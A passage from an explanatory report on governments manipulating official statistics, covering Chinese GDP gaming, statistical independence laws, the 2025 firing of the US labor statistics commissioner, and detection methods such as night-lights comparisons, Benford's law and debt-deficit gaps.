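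*Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) found more evidence of gaming in regions that fell short of their targets, which built more infrastructure, sold more land and borrowed more. Between 2011 and 2019, overly optimistic targets added local government debt worth 14 percent of GDP. Better statistics alone would not stop this, because even correctly calculated GDP counts spending on a useless road as output.

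### Was national growth too high or too low?

Chen and colleagues used value-added tax revenue to test whether the NBS had removed enough of the provinces' exaggeration from the national figure. Firms pay this tax on the difference between their sales and their purchases. Local governments had less reason to inflate this revenue because they had to send most of it to the center. If tax rates and enforcement stay the same, revenue should grow about as fast as the output being taxed.

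Until 2007 or 2008, the NBS's corrections looked roughly right. After that, reported industrial output grew faster than tax revenue, and the corrections did not keep up. Chen and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated national growth by about 1.8 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2016. A second method predicts output from indicators that local officials have less reason to distort. The economist David Dollar, whose comment appeared with the study, compared the tax estimate with a version of the second method that used electricity, rail freight and trade:

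| Period | Overstatement by the tax method (points a year) | Overstatement by the other indicators (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2010–2011 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| 2012–2016 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Almost all of the disagreement between the two methods concerns 2010 and 2011. Dollar suggests that China had changed its tax exemptions for exporters during the global financial crisis, so revenue could have slowed without an equal slowdown in output. He thinks there is good evidence for an overstatement of about one point a year from 2012 to 2016. He notes that the large coastal provinces had fairly reliable data, while ten provinces in the northeast and interior accounted for much of the distortion.

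According to Aragão and Linsi, Clark and others (2017) compared official growth with satellite measurements of the brightness of lights at night and suggested that national growth may have been understated. This doesn't contradict the evidence that provinces exaggerate, because the national figure can still come out too low if the NBS corrects too much.

It does conflict with Chen and colleagues' estimate for the years after 2008. Both results depend on a stable relationship between an indicator and output. Tax changes can break that relationship for revenue, and a shift from factories to offices can change how much light or electricity each unit of output requires. The evidence that provinces overstated growth is strong, because it comes from electricity, tax records, near misses and the provinces' own total. It is less certain whether the national figures were too high or too low, though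 two methods agree for 2012 to 2016, which makes an overstatement more likely in those years.

### Checks that bypass local officials

The best evidence on remedies comes from survey teams that China's central government already had in place. In 2005 the National Bureau of Statistics deployed teams in 40 percent of the country's counties to collect prices, household incomes and harvest figures, and it appointed and paid their members itself. A 2009 reform also required these teams to detect falsified statistics and report the falsification directly to Beijing. Officials could lose their jobs for falsifying figures, and county leaders could be punished merely for failing to notice serious distortion.

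*Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) compared the gap between reported growth and growth in night lights in counties with and without teams, before and after the reform. The gap followed similar paths in both groups until 2009. It then shrank by 0.58 percentage points in counties with teams relative to the others, or about 5 percent of average reported growth.

The NBS might have put its teams in counties that were going to improve anyway. To address this, Nian used the fact that most of the teams had grown out of rural survey teams, which the government assigned to counties by random sampling in 1984. Nian found similar results when using only the differences between counties that came from that assignment.

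The teams seem to have worked by deterrence, since the same leaders exaggerated less once the reform began. County governments also put more emphasis on attracting business, and more firms opened. This fits the multitask model described earlier, because officials have more reason to work for real growth when faking it is riskier.

But the effect was weaker where local institutions were poor, perhaps because officials there could interfere with the teams or win them over. It was also weaker among the leaders who cared most about promotion, and so had the most to gain from a false figure.

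Another reform bypassed the local bureaus. By 2012 large firms across the country were entering their figures directly into an online database that the NBS controlled. *How can governments mitigate statistical data manipulation* (2025) tested the change with Benford's law, a pattern in which the first digits of many kinds of figures are more often low than high, and departures from which can indicate invented numbers. The reform reduced signs of manipulation by about 15 percent of a standard deviation, a modest improvement that came mainly from private firms.

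Direct reporting protects a figure only after the firm has entered it, so local leaders can still press a firm to overstate its income or to pay extra tax that they later refund. State-owned firms may find this pressure harder to resist, which could explain why their data improved less.

In 2019 the NBS also took over calculating provincial GDP, so provincial bureaus can no longer choose a convenient total or count another province's output. But if firms report false data, the NBS can still get the wrong figure. The 2024 revision of the Statistics Law strengthened the rules against falsification. Tougher rules deter officials only if they expect enforcement to continue, however, and Soviet managers had learned that a crackdown could fade within months.

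Lower targets may also help. The median provincial growth target fell from 6 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2026, when only six of the 31 provincial governments set a higher one. Officials with achievable targets have less need to invent growth, but this advantage disappears if actual growth falls as much as the targets do.

### Who checks the center

Survey teams, direct reporting and national calculation all give the central government more control over the data, which helps it identify provinces that falsify their figures. But the public relies on the National Bureau of Statistics to measure the central government's performance, and the bureau is part of that government. Survey teams have a duty to tell Beijing about false county figures, but no duty to tell the public about false national ones.

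The central government can also withhold what it learns. Chen and colleagues found that the NBS did not publish its corrected figures for individual provinces, possibly because it did not want to confront powerful local leaders. It also restricted researchers' access to its survey of industrial firms after 2007. These decisions made the NBS's work harder to check, but they do not show that it falsified national GDP.

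Centralization can also remove useful disagreements between figures. Economists could see that something was wrong when the provinces' GDPs added up to more than the country's. Once the same office calculates both, it can make them agree whether or not the data are right. A Chinese province that depends on the NBS for its GDP figure could not easily contradict the national figure the way Argentina's provinces did with their own price indices.

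## Independence laws under political pressure

Independence laws are meant to protect national statisticians from the governments that employ them. The United States has a looser set of rules instead of a single law. Those rules came under pressure in August 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed the head of an agency that had just reported weak job growth.

### What the laws contain

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) is the shortest model, a list of ten principles that no court enforces. Britain put most of its rules into one law, the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*. Before the Act, the Office for National Statistics answered to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, according to HM Treasury's notes to the Act. American rules are spread across statutes, a regulation and directives from the White House budget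 office.

The rules on appointment and removal matter most, because the head of a statistics office who fears dismissal may not dare to use any other power. The UN principles cover neither. In Britain the monarch, by convention on ministers' advice, appoints the chair of a Statistics Board and the National Statistician, who runs the office. A minister appoints at least five other outside members, who together with the chair outnumber the officials on the board. The minister can dismiss these members only on listed grounds, such as bankruptcy, misconduct or three months' absence. Publishing an unwelcome figure is not a listed ground, but being "unfit" is, and a determined minister might stretch that term. The Act leaves the National Statistician's dismissal to the terms of the job.

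In the United States, the president appoints the commissioner of labor statistics with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code's section *Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation* sets a term of four years "unless sooner removed" and doesn't require the president to give a reason for removal.

The UN principles say that statistical agencies should decide on methods "according to strictly professional considerations". Britain's board sets definitions and methods, and it must consider the National Statistician's advice but can reject it. British law therefore gives the board the final decision, a power that Greek prosecutors accused Andreas Georgiou of taking from his own board.

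Britain has a special rule for the retail prices index because some government bonds rise in value with it. The Board must consult the Bank of England before changing how it calculates the index. If the Bank thinks the change is fundamental and would seriously harm the bondholders, the Board also needs the Chancellor's consent. This protects lenders from the kind of loss that Argentina imposed on its creditors, but it gives the veto to the borrower's finance minister. In 2019 the Board proposed to correct the index, which overstates inflation, and successive chancellors refused to allow it before 2030, even though their refusal kept the government's interest bill higher.

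US law requires statistical agencies to be timely, accurate and objective, and to protect confidential answers. A regulation from the Office of Management and Budget (2024) also places duties on their parent departments, including giving the agencies enough autonomy to maintain their own quality standards.

A fixed release calendar stops a government from holding back bad news until after an election. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), known as Directive No. 3, requires agencies to publish their release dates for the coming year. They may change a date only in "special, unforeseen circumstances", and should normally publish within 22 working days of the end of the period they measured. They must also announce planned changes of method at least three reports in advance. The directive covers 36 economic indicators,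 according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Britain leaves its calendar to a code of practice that the Act requires the Board to write.

Officials who see a figure early can prepare an excuse or press the statisticians to reconsider. Directive No. 3 lets the president see each figure as soon as it is ready, and others no more than half an hour before release. It also made officials wait an hour after a release before commenting, until the budget office cut the wait to 30 minutes in February 2024 (*Fiscal Year 2024 News*). The directive followed a 1971 dispute over how the Nixon administration described unemployment figures (Federal Register, 2008). Nobody punishes a president for breaking it. In June 2018, about an hour before a strong jobs report, Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to the numbers.

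In Britain, ministers set the rules on early access to statistics, and the Act bars the Board's code from covering it. A parliamentary committee asked the government to hand this power to the Board, according to Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*. But the Act lets ministers leave some discretion to the statisticians, which the National Statistician used in 2017 to end early access to the office's own figures.

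Money is the weakest point in all three systems. The UN principles don't mention budgets, and Britain's Board needs a minister's approval for how many staff it employs and on what terms. In the United States, the president proposes each agency's budget and Congress decides it.

The last common clause gives statisticians the right to contradict politicians. The UN principles entitle them to comment on "erroneous interpretation and misuse of statistics", and Britain's Board may publish its concerns about any official figure. Directive No. 3 limits when American officials may talk about a figure, but gives the agencies no power to correct what those officials say.

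### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates job growth each month by surveying employers. Many reply late, so the BLS publishes a first estimate and revises it over the next two months. On 1 August 2025, it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000.

Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day. He called the figures "rigged" and said she had also exaggerated job growth before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris. As evidence he cited two downward revisions, of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs. But BLS had published both before the election, the second only four days before, and an agency trying to help Harris would have waited until afterward.

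Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. None had emerged a year later, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed BLS commissioner in his first term, said that a commissioner doesn't see the figures until the staff have finished them.

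### What the law protected

The law did not protect McEntarfer. She had served about a year and a half of her four-year term when the president fired her, which the words "unless sooner removed" allowed him to do. Earlier presidents had also disliked jobs figures, but by custom they did not fire a commissioner for publishing them.

The law was more useful when Trump tried to replace her. He nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised BLS and suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, but withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators opposed it. Argentina's government had removed a statistician and installed a loyalist in one move, whereas the American statute requires the Senate to approve a replacement. That requirement helped only because a few senators from the president's own party were willing to object.

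On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015, by 51 to 47. McEntarfer had received 86 votes. Senators voted on Matsumoto together with dozens of other nominees, so the difference is weak evidence of what they thought of him. He came from a temporary post at the White House, but Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, welcomed him as an insider with no history of political publications.

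In the year between McEntarfer's dismissal and Matsumoto's confirmation, William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau. It kept publishing unwelcome figures, including job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. Hours before Matsumoto was confirmed, it announced its largest downward revisions to job growth since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. The career staff's routines probably did more than any legal provision to protect the figures from tampering that year. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance. Directive No. 3 requires the announcement, but the staff's power to approve changes rests partly on custom.

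The directive is a weak form of law. The chief statistician writes such directives under the direction of the president's budget chief (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a president could have the release rules rewritten without asking Congress.

The president can also make it easier to fire the people who apply the rules. In June 2026 Trump ended job protection for about 8,000 federal employees, including an unspecified number of statisticians in the budget office, according to the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). His order didn't name BLS staff, but it can cover people elsewhere in a department that a statistical agency depends on, such as lawyers and hiring officers.

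The Commerce Department committed the clearest breach of the clause on methods, also in June. It prohibited the Census Bureau from protecting privacy by adding small random changes to published tables, a technique known as noise infusion. The bureau may still merge categories or leave numbers out, which protects privacy but gives less detail about small places. Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines both the 2018 statute and the 2024 regulation. The order is interference by Prewitt's test, since a department overruled its statisticians on how to produce a statistic. Some objections to noise infusion are respectable, but the regulation let the agency decide whether to use it. The regulation's main check is a review by an inspector general, which the budget office expected each agency to undergo only once every three years.

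### What the dismissal cost

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the value of the trust that Trump's accusation damaged. They used a daily index of economic policy uncertainty, which is based on the number of newspaper articles containing certain terms. The index rose from an average of 251.2 in the week before the dismissal to 378.0 in the week that began with it.

Other news explains part of this rise, so they made two deductions. They first subtracted the effect of the revisions in that morning's jobs report, which they estimated from how much the index had normally moved with the size of the revisions in earlier reports since 1985. This left 118.4 points. They then searched Google for news articles from that week and found 253 that mentioned "uncertainty", of which 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. They attributed the same share of the remaining rise, 18.6 percent or 22 points,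 to the dismissal.

Earlier research had linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. A 22-point rise lasting a week therefore implies a fall of about 0.06 percent (22/90 × 1.1 × 12/52). Applying that percentage to annual GDP of about $31.1 trillion gives a loss of $19.3 billion, which Bloom and colleagues round to $20 billion. They compare this loss with the bureau's budget of $704 million and conclude that trust in its figures yields about $25 for each dollar spent on the bureau.

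The result depends heavily on the share of the rise attributed to the dismissal:

| Share of the remaining rise attributed to the dismissal | Points on the index | Lost output | Loss per budget dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 118.4 | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| 70.4 percent, from articles naming McEntarfer or Adriana Kugler | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| 18.6 percent, from articles mentioning uncertainty | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |

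Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation the same afternoon. Bloom and colleagues treat the middle row as an upper bound because it is based on the assumption that she and McEntarfer were the only causes of the rise.

The largest competing event was Trump's order on the evening of 31 July setting new tariffs on dozens of countries, most of which took effect on 7 August. Newspapers covered the tariffs throughout the week that the study assigns to the dismissal, and the only correction for this is the 18.6 percent share. If an article about a bad day on the stock market mentioned the tariffs, the jobs report and the dismissal together, all of its uncertainty would count toward the dismissal.

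The correction for the jobs report is also limited, because it accounts for the size of the revisions but not their direction or the weak growth in July. Articles about those figures would naturally name the bureau, so some of the 47 may have been about the economy. If half were, the loss would fall to about $10 billion.

The step from the index to GDP is even less secure. Industrial production rises and falls more sharply than the economy as a whole, which consists mostly of services, yet the study applies the same percentage to both. It also multiplies by a full year's GDP. If output fell by 0.06 percent for only three months, the loss would be about $5 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because distrust may last longer than a week of headlines. If the rise in uncertainty had lasted a month, the same method would give a loss of $83.6 billion.

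The dismissal very probably raised uncertainty, but $20 billion is only a rough guess at what that cost. The $25 figure isn't a return on extra funding, because a larger budget would not have prevented the dismissal. Groshen is one of the study's four authors and McEntarfer commented on a draft, so the study comes from people with a stake in the bureau's reputation, though they set out each step openly enough for others to redo it. In August 2026 the bureau again announced large downward revisions, and nobody lost a job over them. If uncertainty rose much less that week than after the dismissal, it would strengthen the case that the dismissal mattered.

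### Britain, Canada and Turkey

British statisticians have used their right to correct ministers many times. In December 2008 Michael Scholar, the Board's first chair, complained publicly that the government had released selected figures on knife crime early, against the advice of its own statisticians. The home secretary apologised to Parliament. In 2017 David Norgrove, the third chair, accused Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of "a clear misuse of official statistics" for claiming that the UK would regain control of £350 million a week after leaving the EU. Johnson rejected the criticism and a few months later said the figure had been too low.

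A rebuke therefore works only on a minister who minds being embarrassed. Rebukes also deal mostly with how politicians use figures, which Prewitt does not count as interference. But they let the public see that the statisticians and the government disagree, and no chair has lost the job for issuing one, whereas McEntarfer lost her job without having criticised anyone.

In 2010 Stephen Harper's government in Canada made the long census questionnaire voluntary, arguing that the state should not force people to answer intrusive questions. The industry minister, Tony Clement, suggested that Statistics Canada was comfortable with the change. The agency's head, Munir Sheikh, resigned that July and wrote publicly that a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory census.

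The voluntary survey went to more households than the compulsory form it replaced, but only about 69 percent answered, compared with 94 percent in 2006. Statistics Canada withheld the results for roughly a quarter of municipalities and similar areas because too few people there had replied. Sending out more forms couldn't make up for the low response rate, because people who ignore a voluntary survey tend to differ from those who answer it. None of the published numbers was false. The next government restored the compulsory form in time for the 2016 census, and nearly 98 percent of households that received it answered.

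Parliament amended the Statistics Act in 2017. The chief statistician now serves a fixed term of up to five years, and the cabinet can remove him or her only for cause. The law also gives the chief statistician authority over methods, which the cabinet can overrule only by a formal order that the minister must present to Parliament. Harper's government could probably have issued such an order, so the amendment makes interference visible but doesn't prevent it. Under the old law, the public learned of Sheikh's disagreement only because he resigned.

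In Turkey, the president appoints and dismisses the head of the statistical institute by decree. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed Sait Erdal Dinçer in January 2022, less than a year after appointing him. Several people had already led the institute since 2019. Under Dinçer, it had just reported annual inflation of 36.1 percent, the highest in 19 years, while Erdoğan was pressing for lower interest rates. Government critics thought this figure was far too low, because ENAG, a group of Turkish academics who calculate their own price index, put inflation at 82.8 percent.

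Official inflation kept rising under his successor and reached 85.5 percent that October, so the dismissal evidently did not stop the institute from publishing high figures. But ENAG's estimate by then was about 185 percent. In 2022 the institute also stopped publishing the average prices of individual products, which outsiders had used to check its index. ENAG's method is open to dispute, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the institute falsified anything. Still, the government has made it difficult for people to believe even an honest head of the institute.

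An American commissioner is hardly better protected against dismissal than a Turkish one, although Trump needed the Senate's consent to install a successor, while Erdoğan could appoint one on his own.

### Weakening an office without a false figure

A president can avoid Senate confirmation by not nominating anyone. The Census Bureau has had no confirmed director since early 2025, and by July 2026 Trump had not nominated one. Only six of the 13 main American statistical agencies had permanent heads at that point. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 12 of 36 leadership posts were vacant.

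Pierson and colleagues found that all 11 agencies for which they had data had lost staff since 2024:

| Agency | Staff in 2024 | Staff in mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −40% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% |

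Most of the staff losses came from dismissals and buyouts across the whole government, which is some evidence that they weren't part of a plan aimed at statistics. The shortage of money also predates this administration. BLS's budget, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a fifth between 2009 and 2026, under presidents of both parties. For 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut the budget by 8 percent, but Congress raised it by 0.6 percent, slightly less than inflation.

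A statistical office short of staff collects less data. In 2025 BLS reduced the sample of prices behind its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so losing a quarter of the prices raises the error by about 15 percent. The index is still compiled honestly, but it is more likely to jump or need explaining, which gives a suspicious politician more to complain about. The same is true of the jobs report when fewer employers reply on time.

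A government shutdown can interrupt any release calendar, even one fixed by a directive. A 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped BLS from collecting data and, for the first time in the bureau's history, left a month without a published unemployment rate. BLS also did not collect most of October's prices. When it resumed, it used a method that in effect treated rents as unchanged that month, and outside economists warned that this would hold down measured inflation until the bureau surveyed the same homes again. The shutdown had nothing to do with statistics, and BLS explained the gap openly.

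Congress cannot always protect an agency by funding it. It gave the National Center for Education Statistics $315 million for 2025, but by the spring of 2026 the Education Department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million of that. Of the 74 studies and data tools that the American Statistical Association tracks at the center, 25 were inactive and nine continued in reduced form, though the national school tests went on.

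Cancelling a survey can also remove the evidence against a policy. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture said it would end its yearly report on how many households struggle to afford food, calling the report redundant, costly and politicised. Congress had cut food aid less than three months before. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed those cuts, argues in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that the loss of staff and surveys could hide the effects of the cuts. The argument holds whether or not the government intends this, since nobody can compare hunger before and after a cut if the government stops measuring it.

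The work of statistical offices can also deteriorate where the law is strong and ministers leave them alone. By late 2023, only about 17 percent of the households approached for Britain's main labour survey were responding, and the statistics office had to suspend some of its unemployment figures, though no minister had asked it to. The 2007 Act protected the statisticians' right to choose their methods, but it could not make households respond.

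## Comparing official figures with outside measures

Researchers outside a government can seldom watch its statisticians at work, but they can check the published figures. Some compare the figures with outside measures, such as satellite images or shop prices. Others search them for patterns that honestly kept records would be unlikely to contain. When researchers find an anomaly, they still have to work out whether tampering or something more ordinary caused it.

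### Night lights

Governments control their GDP figures, but researchers can compare those figures with satellite readings that governments don't control. Economic activity tends to produce light at night, and American military weather satellites have supplied digital records of that light since 1992. The records give each square of roughly a kilometre a brightness from 0 to 63.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the two to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

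ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + a × autocracy + b × ln(light) + c × autocracy × ln(light)

The logarithms (ln) convert the comparison to percentage changes. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as climate, and the year effect removes anything that affects all countries at once, such as a new satellite. The important number is c, which shows whether the same growth in light comes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies.

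Suppose b is 0.3, roughly what earlier research found across countries. If light grows by 10 percent, a full democracy (autocracy score 0) reports about 3 percent more GDP. If c is 0.105, a full autocracy (score 1) reports about 4.05 percent more, which is 35 percent more growth for the same light. Martinez's main estimate is about that large. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and an autocracy with true growth of 2 percent would typically report 2.7 percent.

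This is an average, so it can't show that any particular autocracy falsified its accounts. It also assumes that, without manipulation, light and GDP would be related in the same way under both kinds of government. That assumption could be wrong if autocracies have different industries, are urbanizing faster or are connecting more homes to electricity. Martinez checked these explanations, among others, and the difference remained.

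Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, think such checks don't go far enough, because the relationship between light and GDP varies so much from country to country. They estimated a separate relationship for each country and found much less manipulation. But their method can miss consistent exaggeration. If a government inflates its growth by a third every year, the method treats the inflated figures as part of that country's normal relationship between light and GDP and doesn't detect the manipulation.

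Light is also a poor guide to changes over time. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) reviews three studies of American and Chinese states and counties and shows that places with 1 percent more light than others have nearly 1 percent more GDP. But when the light in one place grows by 1 percent, its GDP usually grows by less than 0.1 percent. In the United States, total light has been falling while GDP has been growing.

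One reason is that satellites mostly detect newly lit land. Gibson and colleagues studied 3,109 American counties from 2012 to 2019 and found that 1 percent more lit area was associated with 0.27 percent more GDP, while brighter light in areas already lit had no reliable relationship with GDP. A restaurant that stays open an hour later adds to GDP, but a satellite probably won't detect the change. Researchers trying to make dark wilderness visible from space needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, and the satellite still failed to detect the light on half the nights.

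These errors make the comparison less precise, but they would explain Martinez's result only if they differed systematically between democracies and autocracies. The best evidence against such a difference comes from an earlier draft, Martinez (2018), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, which examined when the excess growth appeared and in which parts of GDP.

The excess was in investment and government spending, for which statisticians depend on government information. It was absent from household consumption, which statisticians can check against surveys, and from exports and imports, which trading partners also record. It was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that had qualified for cheap World Bank loans, it appeared only after their incomes passed the eligibility limit. An innocent explanation would have to account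 for all of this, so some manipulation seems likely.

The size of the exaggeration is much less certain. The draft, which covered a shorter period, estimated it at 15 to 30 percent in the most autocratic countries, while the published version estimated 35 percent. The draft also recalculated which 20 countries had grown fastest from 1992 to 2008. The number rated free by Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political liberty, rose from four under the official figures to nine under the corrected ones. China's GDP had multiplied by about 3.3 according to its official figures and by about 2.5 after the correction. But the correction assumes that China exaggerated as much as is typical for a country with its political system, and the other evidence on Chinese growth, described earlier, is conflicting.

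### First digits

Another method needs no outside data. In many collections of figures that range from small to very large, about 30 percent begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5 percent with the digit 9. This is Benford's law. The expected share for a first digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d):

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

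Steady growth helps explain why figures often begin with 1 more frequently than with 9. A quantity that grows by 7 percent a year begins with 1 for about ten years as it goes from 100 to 200, but begins with 9 for only about a year and a half as it goes from 900 to 1,000. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly, so an auditor can compare the first digits in a set of accounts with the expected shares.

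A mismatch with Benford's law is weak evidence of fraud, since many honest figures don't follow the law. Yearly inflation rates in a stable country may nearly all begin with 1, 2 or 3. Price limits and rounding rules can also change the digits. Chance has a large effect in small samples. Among 100 genuine figures that follow the law, anywhere from about 21 to 39 could easily begin with a 1. In very large samples, the test can pick up departures too small to matter.

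The test also misses many kinds of tampering. If officials raise every figure by 10 percent, the data still follow Benford's law, because multiplying everything by the same number preserves the pattern. Switching to another accepted method that gives more flattering results may not show up in the digits either.

According to Aragão and Linsi, Michalski and Stoltz (2013) found that balance of payments figures departed from Benford's law in countries under economic strain, including those with current account deficits, fixed exchange rates or a risk that foreign investors would suddenly withdraw their money. These countries have reason to reassure lenders, but they may also keep worse records, which could distort the digits without any intent to deceive.

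### Incomes near aid thresholds

Researchers can also look for figures that cluster on the convenient side of a limit, as Lyu and colleagues did with Chinese growth targets. The World Bank uses income per person to help decide which countries qualify for grants and cheap loans, so a government near the limit may want its country to look slightly poorer. If the limit is $1,000 and unusually many countries report about $990, some governments have probably adjusted their figures.

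Kerner and others (2017) found such a pattern in developing countries' reported incomes, and according to Martinez's draft, it appeared in countries that relied heavily on aid. The test can't identify which countries just below the limit cheated, because some really do have incomes of $990. It also needs many countries near the limit, and it can't detect a government that understates national income by a wide margin.

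### Debt that the deficit does not explain

A government that spends more than it collects usually borrows the difference, so its debt should grow by about as much as its deficit. If debt grows by 4 billion euros and the reported deficit is 2 billion, the other 2 billion needs an explanation. Statisticians call it the stock-flow adjustment:

stock-flow adjustment = increase in debt − deficit

Debt can rise by more than the deficit for legitimate reasons. A government may borrow to buy shares, or a fall in its currency may increase the value of its foreign debt. But the difference can also show that the government has left spending out of the deficit. In 2002 Eurostat challenged Portugal because it would not provide information about 7.4 billion euros of subsidies to seven state companies, including the Lisbon metro. Portugal had recorded regular payments to cover companies' losses as purchases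 of shares, which don't count towards the deficit.

Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, looked for this kind of accounting in 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007. They also scored how open each country's budget was, for example whether independent auditors checked the yearly accounts. Where budgets were least open, unexplained debt rose as an election approached. In Portugal and Italy, it was larger by about 0.5 percent of GDP for each year closer to the election, and in Greece by about 1 percent. They found no such pattern in countries with open budgets.

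Alt and colleagues then examined the components of unexplained debt in the six countries with suitable data. Share purchases and unrecorded bills accounted for nearly all of the pattern, which makes deliberate misrecording a more likely explanation. At Portugal's level of openness, the two together came to about 0.6 percent of GDP, enough to help a government stay under a deficit limit of 3 percent.

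The method can fail when a government hides both sides of a transaction. Senegal's officials kept bank loans out of the debt figures and kept the spending those loans financed out of the budget, so the loans would not have created a gap between the two.

### When governments manipulate most

Across these methods, signs of manipulation are clearest when a government faces a hard target set from outside, an election or financial trouble. The EU's deficit limit is the best-studied target. Alt and colleagues found that unexplained debt grew in the less open countries after the limit took effect in 1998. An outside limit can therefore make the figures used to enforce it less reliable, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

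Good figures are briefly more valuable to a government around an election. Aragão and Linsi report that Gandrud and Hallerberg (2017) found stronger signs of tampering in European debt figures before surprise elections than before scheduled ones. A government that knows the election date can raise spending in time to please voters, while one caught by surprise may only have time to alter its accounts.

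In a slump, honest figures get worse just when a government most needs to reassure voters and lenders. Alt and colleagues found that less open countries had more unexplained debt when growth was below trend, and Martinez found in a draft paper that autocracies exaggerated more in bad years.

This list probably also reflects the methods used. Most of them detect changes, such as a jump at a limit or a rise before an election, so they can easily miss a government that exaggerates by the same amount every year. Aragão and Linsi add that most of the biases these studies find are modest.

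### Prices from shop websites

The simplest outside measure repeats the official measurement with different data. In Argentina, the economist Alberto Cavallo did this with online prices. Software recorded product prices from the websites of large retailers, compared each price with the earlier price of the same product, and combined the changes into an index. An early version of the index, which a website began publishing in March 2008 and updated daily, showed inflation about three times as high as the official rate.

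*Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) compares a later version of the index with three other unofficial measures: an average of nine provincial indexes, an index run by Graciela Bevacqua's think tank, and an average of private estimates that opposition members of Congress published. All four gave similar results, on average about 10 percentage points above the official rate. Because they used different data and methods, they are unlikely to all be wrong by about the same amount.

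Two of these measures were also hard for the government to suppress. It was fining Argentine consultancies for their inflation estimates, but members of Congress were immune from prosecution, and PriceStats, which produced the online index, was based in the United States. The Economist stopped printing Argentina's official inflation rate in February 2012 and used the PriceStats index instead.

Large retailers' websites don't list rents, haircuts or bus fares, so an index built from their prices leaves these out. A government can also influence prices at the shops that an index covers. In February 2013 Argentina extended its price controls to hundreds of products, concentrating on leading brands and large supermarket chains. Inflation in the online index fell from 25.8 percent in January to 17.7 percent in May.

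The index was correct about the shops it covered, but those were the shops where the government was holding prices down. Guillermo Moreno had wanted INDEC's list of shops in 2006, presumably to hold prices down in those shops. By 2013 the government didn't need a leaked list, because it was obvious which retailers an online index would use. Under this report's definitions, this counts as gaming the outside measure. An index of prices in small shops would have been harder to influence, but slower and more expensive to produce.

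### Does an independent office make a difference?

If outside measures can detect manipulation, they might also show which institutions prevent it. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, investigated this using data on 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. They predicted each country's GDP from its average brightness at night, then treated official GDP above the prediction as possible overstatement and GDP below it as possible understatement. They tested whether the size of the gap was related to five features of each country, controlling for democracy, mix of industries and the informal economy.

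The table gives their main results. Each number shows how much the gap changes, in standard deviations, when a feature rises by one standard deviation. A negative number means the gap shrinks. Standard errors, which measure uncertainty from chance, are in parentheses. Scores for office independence exist only for African countries.

| Feature | Overstatement, all countries | Overstatement, Africa | Understatement, all countries | Understatement, Africa |
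|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the statistical office | – | 0.04 (0.04) | – | −0.11 (0.07) |
| Press freedom | −0.02 (0.04) | 0.04 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.06) | −0.14 (0.09) |
| Economic openness | −0.17 (0.02) | −0.17 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.04) | −0.05 (0.10) |
| Political openness | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.28 (0.10) | −0.29 (0.02) | −0.55 (0.10) |
| Decentralization | 0.08 (0.03) | 0.11 (0.05) | 0.14 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.10) |
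| Democracy | −0.17 (0.06) | −0.19 (0.08) | −0.15 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.09) |
| Observations | 397 | 110 | 124 | 51 |

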